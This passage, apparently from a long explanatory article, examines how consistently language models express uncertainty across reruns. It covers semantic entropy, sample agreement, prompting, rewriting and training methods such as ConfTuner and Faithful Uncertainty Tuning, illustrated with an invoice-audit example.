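Every run needs a new session with the same model, settings, records and prompt. If the auditor asks again in the same conversation, the earlier answer becomes part of the input and the model may repeat it. A chatbot's memory feature should be off because it can carry earlier answers into new sessions and make the answers artificially consistent.

The auditor then sorts the answers by claim, ignoring hedges. One pile is for reports of a double payment and another for reports of a single payment. Reports that leave out the invoice need their own pile, because an omission could mean the model found nothing wrong or just kept the report short. Finally, the auditor counts the hedges in each pile.

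| Claims | Hedges | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All agree | None | The claim is stable, though it could still be false. |
| All agree | Some | The claim is stable, and chance probably decides the wording. |
| All agree | All | The model may have a steady reason for doubt, or it may hedge everything. |
| Split | None | The flat wording hides the instability. |
| Split | Most | The hedges fit the instability. |

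If all the reports find a double payment but some hedge it, the auditor should look for reasons in the hedged ones rather than pick the report with the most convenient tone. If one of them mentions that a transfer has no invoice number, the auditor can check the records. If the number is missing, that weakens the reports that state the double payment as fact just as much.

The number of hedges may also help indicate whether the claim is true. In the invented example used earlier, 80% of claims are true, and the model hedges 35% of true claims and 60% of false ones. After one hedged report, the chance of a double payment is 70%. If only one of five further runs hedges, the chance rises to about 90%. If two hedge, it is 77%, and if all five do, it falls to 14%. These figures assume that every true claim has the same 35% chance of a hedge in each run. If the model always hedges certain kinds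 of finding, true or not, the reruns add much less information.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*, turn the sorting into a number, using ten answers per question. The number is semantic entropy, which Ji and colleagues compared with verbal uncertainty. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that in the context of the question neither could be true without the other. The full method weights the groups by token probabilities. A simpler version, which works with any chatbot, needs only the number of answers $n_c$ in each group and the total $k$:

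$$H = -\sum_c \frac{n_c}{k} \ln \frac{n_c}{k}$$

Suppose five of ten reports, each from a separate run, state the double payment as fact, three present it as a suspicion, and two report a single payment. Grouping the reports by claim gives groups of eight and two, so the entropy is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or about 0.50. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by its maximum possible value so that tests with different numbers of runs are comparable. Here the maximum is ln 10, and the result is 0.22. If all ten reports claimed a double payment, the entropy would be zero, however many hedged.

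That result depends on the grouping rule. "I suspect invoice 4417 was paid twice" doesn't entail that it was, since a suspicion can be wrong. A strict rule could therefore produce groups of five, three and two, with an entropy of 1.03, more than double the earlier figure. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses such a rule, separating answers that are merely compatible.

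For one experiment on biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, which merges two answers if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule would probably merge hedged and unhedged versions of a claim, because "paid twice" entails "possibly paid twice". The researchers also asked GPT-4 to answer in as few words as possible, partly because it otherwise hedged heavily. Semantic entropy may therefore count a hedged answer as the same claim or as a different one, but either way it doesn't measure how much the certainty varies.

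The software that judges entailment makes mistakes too. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested standard tools on pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as a three-word reply naming Paris and a full sentence identifying it as the French capital. The tools gave these pairs an average similarity score of only 0.29. A similar difference in length could lead the software to put a flat finding and a hedged one with a long caveat in different groups. A person can group half a dozen reports by hand and avoid this problem.

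Long reports are harder to compare across runs because each run may cover different findings. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues had a model split each text into single claims and, for each claim, write six questions it might answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three times. For the invoice finding, a suitable question would be "How many times did the company pay invoice 4417?", which doesn't give away the finding. This method no longer reruns the original prompt, though, and a report with 30 findings would need 540 short answers.

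### Does disagreement reveal errors?

Farquhar and colleagues measured the 0.79 average AUROC mentioned earlier for semantic entropy. Entropy that treats every rewording as a different answer reached only 0.69. The models they tested are now old, but newer ones show a similar pattern.

In *When Models Hesitate*, a student workshop paper from the ACL computational linguistics conference, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) measured "answer instability", the entropy of a model's final answers, without using software to compare meanings. They gave 130 prompts to two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models, five times each at a temperature of 0.7, and took the most common answer to each prompt as the model's response.

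| Five runs | Cases | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 421 | 40 | 9.5% |
| Any disagreement | 99 | 61 | 61.6% |

A single dissenting run is therefore a strong warning, at least on tasks like these. But the runs all agreed in 40 of the 101 errors, so a user who checked only the split cases would miss those 40. The signal was also much weaker on maths problems (AUROC 0.68) and multiple-choice questions (0.66) than on prompts with a formatting rule (0.96). For the prompts with a formatting rule, the researchers' software grouped answers by whether they obeyed the rule, so a user with that software could check an answer directly without any reruns.

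Agreement between samples is also a better measure of confidence than the model's own estimate of how sure it is. In *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (AAAI conference, 2025), Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues tested 11 models on nine sets of reasoning problems, drawing 40 samples per problem at a temperature of 0.4. They used the share of samples that gave the most common answer as a confidence score. They compared this with asking some of the models to state their confidence as a percentage or choose a phrase from a scale that ran from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better.

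| Model | Agreement between runs | Stated phrase | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.273 |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.181 |

The phrases did no worse than the percentages, but both were clearly worse than agreement. The models chose from a fixed list, so this doesn't test the hedges they would write unprompted.

### How many runs are enough?

Lyu and colleagues found that three to five samples gave much more reliable confidence scores than one, and that the improvement usually levelled off at 15 to 20. These results are averages over many questions, and five runs reveal little about a single claim.

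Suppose the true agreement rate is $p$, meaning that a fresh run reports the double payment with probability $p$. This is the intrinsic confidence defined earlier, if every other run contradicts the claim. The chance that $n$ independent runs all report it is $p^n$. The lowest rate that is still compatible with unanimous agreement at the 95% level is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$p^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

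If all five runs report a double payment, the lower 95% confidence bound on how often the model reports one is about 55%. A model that reported a single payment in the other 45% of runs would still report a double payment five times in a row about one time in twenty. The original report doesn't count towards the five, because the auditor chose the claim from it.

| Fresh runs | Lower bound if all agree | Lower bound if one disagrees |
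|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 14% |
| 5 | 55% | 34% |
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 20 | 86% | 78% |
| 59 | 95% | 92% |

Small samples give equally imprecise estimates of how often a model hedges. If it hedges in two of five runs, the true rate could be from about 5% to 85%. Five runs are enough to expose a very unstable claim or to show that both wordings occur, but they can't distinguish a model that hedges this finding a quarter of the time from one that hedges it half the time.

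### When every run makes the same mistake

The bounds in the table apply to agreement between answers, not to their truth. As Farquhar said in the University of Oxford (2024) announcement of the *Nature* paper, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

Such mistakes can be common on hard questions. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 for each question they covered. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the full GPT-4.1 model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. That answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, while the model's most common answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so high agreement was only a slightly better sign of a correct answer. Agreement was more useful with the smaller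 GPT-4.1 mini when it reasoned step by step. Its high-agreement answers were wrong 28% of the time, compared with 42% overall.

Asking the same question again can also miss common misconceptions, because models repeat popular falsehoods consistently. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a test built around such misconceptions.

Reasoning before answering may make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing their weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions, the chance of a match rose from 59% to 77%. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, but the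 mistakes that remain may be harder to catch by asking again.

Anything that all the runs share can produce false agreement. Ding found that some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions came from the position of an option, and according to Althoubi, shuffling the options cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. In the invoice example, the runs share the payment records. Comparing those records with the bank statement would expose a clerk's duplicate entry, which might go undetected in a hundred runs.

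If the runs disagree, giving hedged reports less weight may not help the auditor decide which claim has the most support. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting answers by signs of confidence, in 280 combinations of method, model and question set, and found none reliably better than counting every answer equally.

### Rewording the question

Rewording the question can make the runs less alike. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared asking GPT-3.5 one version of a trivia question six times with asking six paraphrases once each. The AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.756 to 0.803 with the paraphrases. Asking a single version twelve times gave 0.801, so paraphrasing did about as well with half the runs. The gain was smaller on Natural Questions, from 0.602 to 0.620.

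The benefit may depend on post-training. With a different measure of spread and twelve answers per trivia question, paraphrasing raised the Llama 2 chat model's AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836, but the base version's only from 0.875 to 0.881. All these models are several generations old, and current ones may not gain as much.

Rewording the question can help an auditor decide whether to trust the claim of a double payment, but testing whether the model wrote "I suspect" by chance requires running the identical prompt again.

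### One long run instead of many short ones

Generating five extra reports makes the job six times as expensive, and someone has to read them all. Yarin Gal, the senior researcher on the *Nature* paper, told the University of Oxford that where reliability matters, this kind of check is "a small price to pay". The check seems worthwhile for a large refund claim, but less so for every line of a routine report.

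A less compute-intensive option might be to have the model reason for longer in one run. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested this with DeepSeek R1-32B on 270 questions. The model gave an answer and a percentage confidence, either immediately or after a fixed amount of reasoning. If the reasoning ended early, the software added "Wait" to make the model continue. They compared the stated confidence with the semantic entropy of ten short answers produced without reasoning.

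| Method | Average tokens | AUROC, facts | AUROC, maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence, 200 tokens of reasoning | 223 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 218 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

For factual questions, stated confidence after 200 tokens of reasoning detected errors almost as well as semantic entropy, using about the same amount of compute. For maths, reaching that level took about 3,500 tokens. The maths comparison is a little awkward because the two methods were detecting errors in quite different sets of answers. The most common of the ten short answers was right only 25% of the time, compared with 56% for the answers after 200 tokens of reasoning.

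Podolak and Verma think that reasoning helps because the model writes out alternative answers, much as repeated sampling does. To test this, they had GPT-4o-mini read only the reasoning and predict DeepSeek's final answer. With the longest reasoning, the uncertainty in those predictions detected DeepSeek's errors about as well as DeepSeek's own stated confidence did (AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.85). They conclude that the model has no hidden confidence signal to report. Their evidence doesn't establish this, since reasoning could also help a model express a signal it already has, as Guo and colleagues' training experiment, described earlier, suggests.

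If the auditor wants to know how far to trust the claim of a double payment, one run with long reasoning could be a reasonable substitute for several short ones. But the experiment measured percentages rather than wording, and the model still samples the words of its report after long reasoning. To find out whether "I suspect" would appear again, the auditor would still have to run the prompt again.

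## Can a model be made to hedge consistently?

A developer could make a model hedge consistently by telling it to begin every finding with "I suspect". The two reports on invoice 4417 would then match, but every other finding, true or false, would begin the same way, so the auditor would learn nothing from the phrase. An auditor needs wording that suits the claim on average and stays the same when another run makes the same claim. A score based on the squared gap between wording and confidence includes both the error in the average wording and the variation between runs, so a method can improve the score by reducing only one of them.

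Researchers have tried instructions, rewriting and further training. They mostly report the gap as a whole, so readers have to work out how much of an improvement comes from steadier wording.

### Telling the model to examine itself

Ordinary prompts help only a little. Liu and colleagues tested five models with 12 kinds of prompt, including worked examples, personas, promised rewards and permission to use filler words. The better ones raised a model's average cMFG on factual questions by up to 0.08, but none worked for every model and dataset.

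Their own method, MetaFaith, draws on metacognition, or awareness of one's own thinking. One language model, either GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, follows a "master prompt" to write instructions for another, using one of three strategies. The instructions either tell the model to write out reflections on its confidence, describe it as an agent with high "metacognitive sensitivity" (a good sense of its own uncertainty), or combine that description with examples of hedging language. The developer then puts the instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a user's request, so the method needs no access to the model's weights.

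The combined strategy worked best, improving faithfulness by up to 61% across 14 models and ten datasets. The largest rise in a model's average cMFG was 0.30 over no request to hedge and 0.24 over a short request. Accuracy changed little. Human judges preferred the new answers to those from the short request in 83% of comparisons, counting only outright wins.

The researchers also tested the ingredients separately on PopQA. These are the cMFG scores with instructions written by GPT-4o:

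| Model | Short request | Hedging examples only | Self-awareness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The hedging examples alone produced roughly half or more of the improvement, so Liu and colleagues seem to overstate the importance of the metacognitive framing when they call it crucial. None of the scores exceeds 0.75, the score a model could get by attaching the same moderate hedge to every answer.

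Liu and Cohan gave four models a metacognitive prompt and measured the average intrinsic confidence behind each hedge. The prompt made these averages vary less, relative to their mean, in all four models. Their standard deviation fell from 29% of the mean to 13% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 22% to 15% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reader would therefore learn less from seeing "probably" instead of "possibly". Liu and Cohan suggest that the prompt changes wording without a matching change in how hedges relate to internal confidence. Perhaps it makes models hedge more often, which corrects their tendency to sound certain, without helping them choose the right hedge.

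Neither paper measured how much the wording of one claim varies between runs. The standard error of at most 0.01 that Liu and colleagues report describes how a model's average score varied across 20 versions of the instructions. They sampled 20 more answers per question, but only to check whether the claims agreed. A system prompt changes the probability of a hedge, but the wording is still sampled at random. If the prompt raised the probability of "I suspect" from 0.4 to 0.7, two runs would differ 42% of the time, down from 48%.

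### Rewriting the finished answer

Another approach is to let the model answer as usual and then edit the hedge. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats the certainty of a sentence as a range of readings, because people take "probably" to mean different things. It describes the range with a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The mean, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, is the typical reading, and $\alpha+\beta$ is larger when readers agree more closely.

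The software first estimates confidence in the answer. It can have three small language models, standing in for readers, rate how certain the answer sounds. It can also use token probabilities, or sample 20 answers and count how many share the most common meaning. A correction fitted to questions with known answers then adjusts the mean $\mu$:

$$\mu' = \sigma(w \cdot \text{logit}(\mu) + b)$$

Here $\text{logit}(\mu)$ is $\ln(\mu/(1-\mu))$, $\sigma$ is its inverse, and $w$ and $b$ are the two fitted numbers. Next, the software searches a list of hedges, each with its own distribution of readings. It shortlists the 30 with the closest means and keeps the five whose whole distributions fit best. A language model then rewrites the answer with those five as guidance.

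Suppose 16 of 20 runs report that the company paid invoice 4417 twice. The starting distribution has $\alpha = 16$ and $\beta = 4$, so its mean is 0.8. If claims with that much agreement have proved true only 70% of the time, the correction lowers the mean to 0.7. The software then searches for phrases that readers take to mean about 70%, perhaps "probably."

On questions like those used to fit the correction, the method reduced calibration error by up to 58% and Faithfulness Divergence by up to 66%. Faithfulness Divergence measures how much a reader would have to change their mind on learning the truth, with a heavier penalty when readers had agreed. It does not measure the model's own consistency. Wrong answers that sounded confident scored 2.93 on average when readers agreed closely and 0.49 when they were divided. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the divergence fell by only 10% to 22%,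 depending on how the software estimated confidence.

The list of hedges seems to help. When Yeh and colleagues gave the rewriting model the target distribution without the list, it preserved the content equally well, but the certainty of its sentences followed the target less closely.

Whether rewriting would reduce the spread between runs depends on how the software makes its starting estimate. If it rates the draft's wording, "was paid twice" and "I suspect" get different starting numbers, and the correction will normally leave them different. If it counts agreement among 20 answers, both drafts should get nearly the same target, because they make the same claim. Some noise would remain, because 20 answers give only a rough estimate and the rewriting model still has five hedges to choose from. Yeh and colleagues did not test this, since they model variation between readers, not between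 runs.

### A loss that penalises wavering

Further training can change the probabilities behind the draw. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, trained models to state a percentage after each answer. The training software reads the probability $q_c$ of each confidence level $c$ that the model could state, with 70% counting as 0.7, and checks whether the answer was right ($y = 1$) or wrong ($y = 0$). The loss is

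$$L = \sum_{c} q_c\,(c - y)^2$$

This is the Brier score the model would get on average if it sampled its percentage many times for the same answer.

Suppose findings like the double payment are true 75% of the time, and the model can write only "70%" or "90%". The expected loss is the sum of the two terms in the middle columns and 0.1875, which is unavoidable because nobody knows whether any one finding is true.

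| What the model writes | Squared error of the average | Spread | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.1900 |
| Always 90% | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.2100 |
| 70% in three runs out of four, otherwise 90% | 0 | 0.0075 | 0.1950 |

The mixture averages exactly 75%, but its loss is higher than that of always writing 70%, because the software squares the error for each percentage before averaging. If it averaged the percentages first, the mixture would have the lowest loss, at 0.1875, and training would not push the model to remove the spread.

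Li and colleagues prove this for any number of levels. The expected loss is a weighted average of the losses for the individual tokens, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. A model therefore minimises the loss by always writing the level closest to its true chance of being right. In theory, minimising the loss both corrects the average and removes the spread.

The training took four minutes and 2,000 examples from HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts. These are averages over five question sets, including HotpotQA:

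| Model | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 → 0.108 | 0.592 → 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 → 0.287 | 0.616 → 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 → 0.188 | 0.522 → 0.681 |

The percentages became better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably. But Li and colleagues tested the trained models with greedy decoding, so the results don't show whether the spread disappeared. The probabilities $q_c$, which the training software already computes, would show this directly.

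Some of the improvement in calibration carried over to verbal hedges. When the researchers asked the trained Llama model to express uncertainty in its answer, it wrote phrases such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken". GPT-4o converted these to percentages, and their calibration error was 0.148, compared with 0.191 for the untrained model's phrases. The proof doesn't cover these phrases because it requires a list of tokens with fixed values.

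The position of the hedge may matter too. The trained Llama model's calibration error was 0.177 when it output its confidence before the answer and 0.108 when it did so afterwards. "I suspect" comes before the claim, so the model has to generate it before "twice".

### Training on the model's own agreement

Unlike Li and colleagues' method, the one in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* does not require knowing which answers are correct. To apply this method, called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, the researchers sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA. For each answer, they calculated the share of the other nine that did not contradict it and chose a phrase expressing confidence based on that share. They used "certain" for a share above 0.9, "very likely" for 0.8 to 0.9, "quite likely" for 0.7 to 0.8, and so on down to "impossible". They then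 trained the model on its own answers with these phrases added.

If eight of ten answers state that the company paid invoice 4417 twice, each of the eight matches seven of the other nine. That share is 0.78, so all eight get "quite likely". In the training examples for that question, the claim therefore always appears with the same degree of certainty.

Training raised the PopQA cMFG scores of three open models to between 0.71 and 0.79, compared with 0.55 to 0.59 when the researchers asked the original models to express uncertainty. For the largest model, the scores were almost as high on two other sets of questions, and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points. Putting the hedging phrase within the sentence worked better than adding it at the end, which does not fit well with the ConfTuner result on position. But the two studies compare confidence with different things, and a phrase added by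 template may be harder to learn.

Several sampled answers printed by the researchers show the same pattern as the invoice reports. Asked who directed the film *Anything Else*, the trained model named Woody Allen in four of five samples. It called this "certain" once, "very likely" twice and "quite likely" once. Taking the midpoint of each phrase's range as its decisiveness gives a spread of about 0.007, roughly a ninth of the 0.06 in the invoice example. One question is far too little to generalise from, but it shows that the spread can remain after this training.

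Noise in the labels could explain it. Suppose the model gives a certain kind of answer in 80% of runs. Among nine other samples, the number that agree will vary by chance:

| Agreeing answers out of nine | Phrase in the training data | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | certain | 13% |
| 8 | very likely | 30% |
| 7 | quite likely | 30% |
| 5 or 6 | likely | 24% |
| 4 or fewer | possible or weaker | 2% |

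Across many such questions, the training data pairs all these phrases with answers in which the model is equally confident. Training then teaches the model to reproduce the mixture, just as pretraining did with the mixture of hedged and flat reports. The variance of the labels would be 0.8 × 0.2 / 9, or about 0.018, with 9 samples per question, and about 0.002 with 100.

The researchers compared ways of choosing tokens, though they did not calculate the spread within a claim. Sampled answers scored 0.76, greedy answers 0.78, and top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.7 scored 0.80. Random sampling therefore did little harm to the average score. In another version, they switched at random between two sets of phrases while preparing the data, which meant the same confidence could become "very likely" or "highly probable". That version scored 0.80, so a model can express certainty consistently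 without using identical words.

The bottom of the scale is a bigger problem for readers. After training, the largest model called 34% of its greedy PopQA answers "impossible" and another 20% "almost impossible". If a model's answer is that invoice 4417 was paid twice, writing "It is unlikely that invoice 4417 was paid twice" turns that answer into a denial. Low agreement between runs may mean only that the model doesn't know, so "I don't know" would often be more honest.

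### A score at the end or a marker along the way

A long report may need a warning before the model settles on a finding. Guo and colleagues greatly reduced overconfidence by training on a final confidence score. They also trained a model to write a special marker during its reasoning whenever it was uncertain. The reward for a correct answer was 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, and the reward for a wrong answer was −2 without the marker and 0 with it.

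If the chance of a correct answer is $p$ and the marker doesn't affect it, then with these numbers using the marker scores $3.5p$ on average. Leaving it out scores $5p - 2(1-p)$, or $7p - 2$. Using the marker therefore gives a higher average score when $p$ is below 4/7, about 57%. A model that followed this rule perfectly would have no spread, since it would always use the marker below that threshold and never above it.

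With training, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59% across six sets of factual questions. Accuracy also rose, from 18% to 29%, but part of that gain may be due to formatting, because the model ended with a proper answer line only 59% of the time before training and almost always did afterwards.

Guo and colleagues then used each signal to decide when to search for documents. With the final score, the model searched for 48% of questions and got 41.6% exactly right, slightly more than the 40.9% it got right with the marker, which led it to search for 61%. But only the marker can show where the reasoning became doubtful, for instance at the transfer with no invoice number. The main results do not include repeated runs to test whether the marker reappears at the same point.

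### When a steady habit is the obstacle

Reinforcement learning can correct only what the model tries. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three models and found that fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 0.5. Wrong answers were also bunched at a few high values. For a model choosing among confidence values, they show that the push on each value is

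$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $\eta_i$ is the logit of value $i$, $\pi_i$ is its probability, $u_i$ is its expected reward, and $J$ is the average reward over all values.

Suppose the right confidence in the double payment is 60%, but the model writes "95%" in 99 runs out of 100 and "60%" in only one. With a squared-error reward, the push towards "60%" is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.35², or about 0.0012. If the model wrote each value half the time, the push would be 0.031, about 25 times as strong. A model that makes the same mistake every time is therefore hard to correct, so some variation between runs is useful during training, even though a reader would want it gone afterwards.

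Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 responses per question and set each response's target confidence to the average of the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If the model is right 80% of the time, its correct responses get a target of 0.9 and its wrong ones 0.4. They then select equal numbers of responses for each target value, because 61% of the targets would otherwise be 0 or 1. The model learns reasoning only from the correct responses but confidence from all of them.

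The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on eight maths tests and eight general ones. The reward training shown there uses Guo and colleagues' final score, written in a different form, as its reward.

| Training | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Reward only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
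| CalibSFT, then reward | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Reward training helped even without CalibSFT, so the bunched starting values slow it down but don't prevent it from working. Combining CalibSFT with reward training gave the best results on every measure, and CalibSFT also improved calibration and discrimination with four other kinds of reward training.

Wang and colleagues come closer than the other groups to measuring variation between runs, because they count how many different confidence values a model samples for each question during training. But they count numbers rather than phrases, and they pool responses that give different answers. A model that always stated 90% confidence in one answer and 40% in another would therefore produce two values, even though its confidence in each claim never varied.

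### Learning to sound doubtful

The second row of that table shows a risk of training on hedged examples. On the general tests, CalibSFT alone nearly halved the calibration error, but the AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612. The model expressed less confidence overall, but its confidence became less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones. An auditor would get a report with more hedging and less guidance on what to check.

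A model's hedging can fail to match its doubt, as when Ji and colleagues steered models into sounding less certain. Training could teach a model a similar shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions an obscure film. On a test made up of such questions, the shortcut might be mistaken for self-knowledge.

Some evidence suggests that models also learn more than a style. ConfTuner raised the average AUROC of all three models, even though four of the five question sets were not used in training. Guo and colleagues found that, on factual questions, a simple classifier could predict wrong answers from the model's internal activity around the first marker. None of these experiments used audit reports, where a model might learn to hedge any finding that mentions a supplier dispute.

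### When the labels go out of date

A label such as "quite likely" describes the model as it was when it produced the ten samples. If the developer later trains the model on better accounting examples, it might report the double payment in every run but keep the old hedge. Adding the bank statement to the prompt could also make all the answers agree, while the model keeps a hedge it learned from similar questions without a bank statement.

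Fine-tuning can also make its own labels out of date by changing the answers they describe. This seems to be a small problem for Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. The researchers compared 20 answers per question before and after training, and the mix of claims differed only slightly more than it did between two sets of samples from the original model. They did not test the model after later updates.

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels during training because it scores the model's current answers. Guo and colleagues compared it with two kinds of fine-tuning on fixed confidence labels. The fixed labels reduced the share of wrong answers that had a confidence above 0.5 from 88.5% to between 7% and 9%, but exact-match accuracy fell from 24.5% to between 21% and 22%. Reinforcement learning reduced the share to 3.2% and raised accuracy to 27.4%. Stale labels may have contributed to the difference,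 but the methods differ in too many other ways to say how much. The model's hedges can also go out of date once reinforcement learning stops.

Fresh labels are practical for small models. Preparing the data for Faithful Uncertainty Tuning took 15 hours, and training each model took about two and a half hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. Rewriting should be easier to maintain. Its list of hedges depends on how readers understand them, so after a model update the developer could keep the list and refit only $w$ and $b$, using a new set of answers already checked for accuracy.
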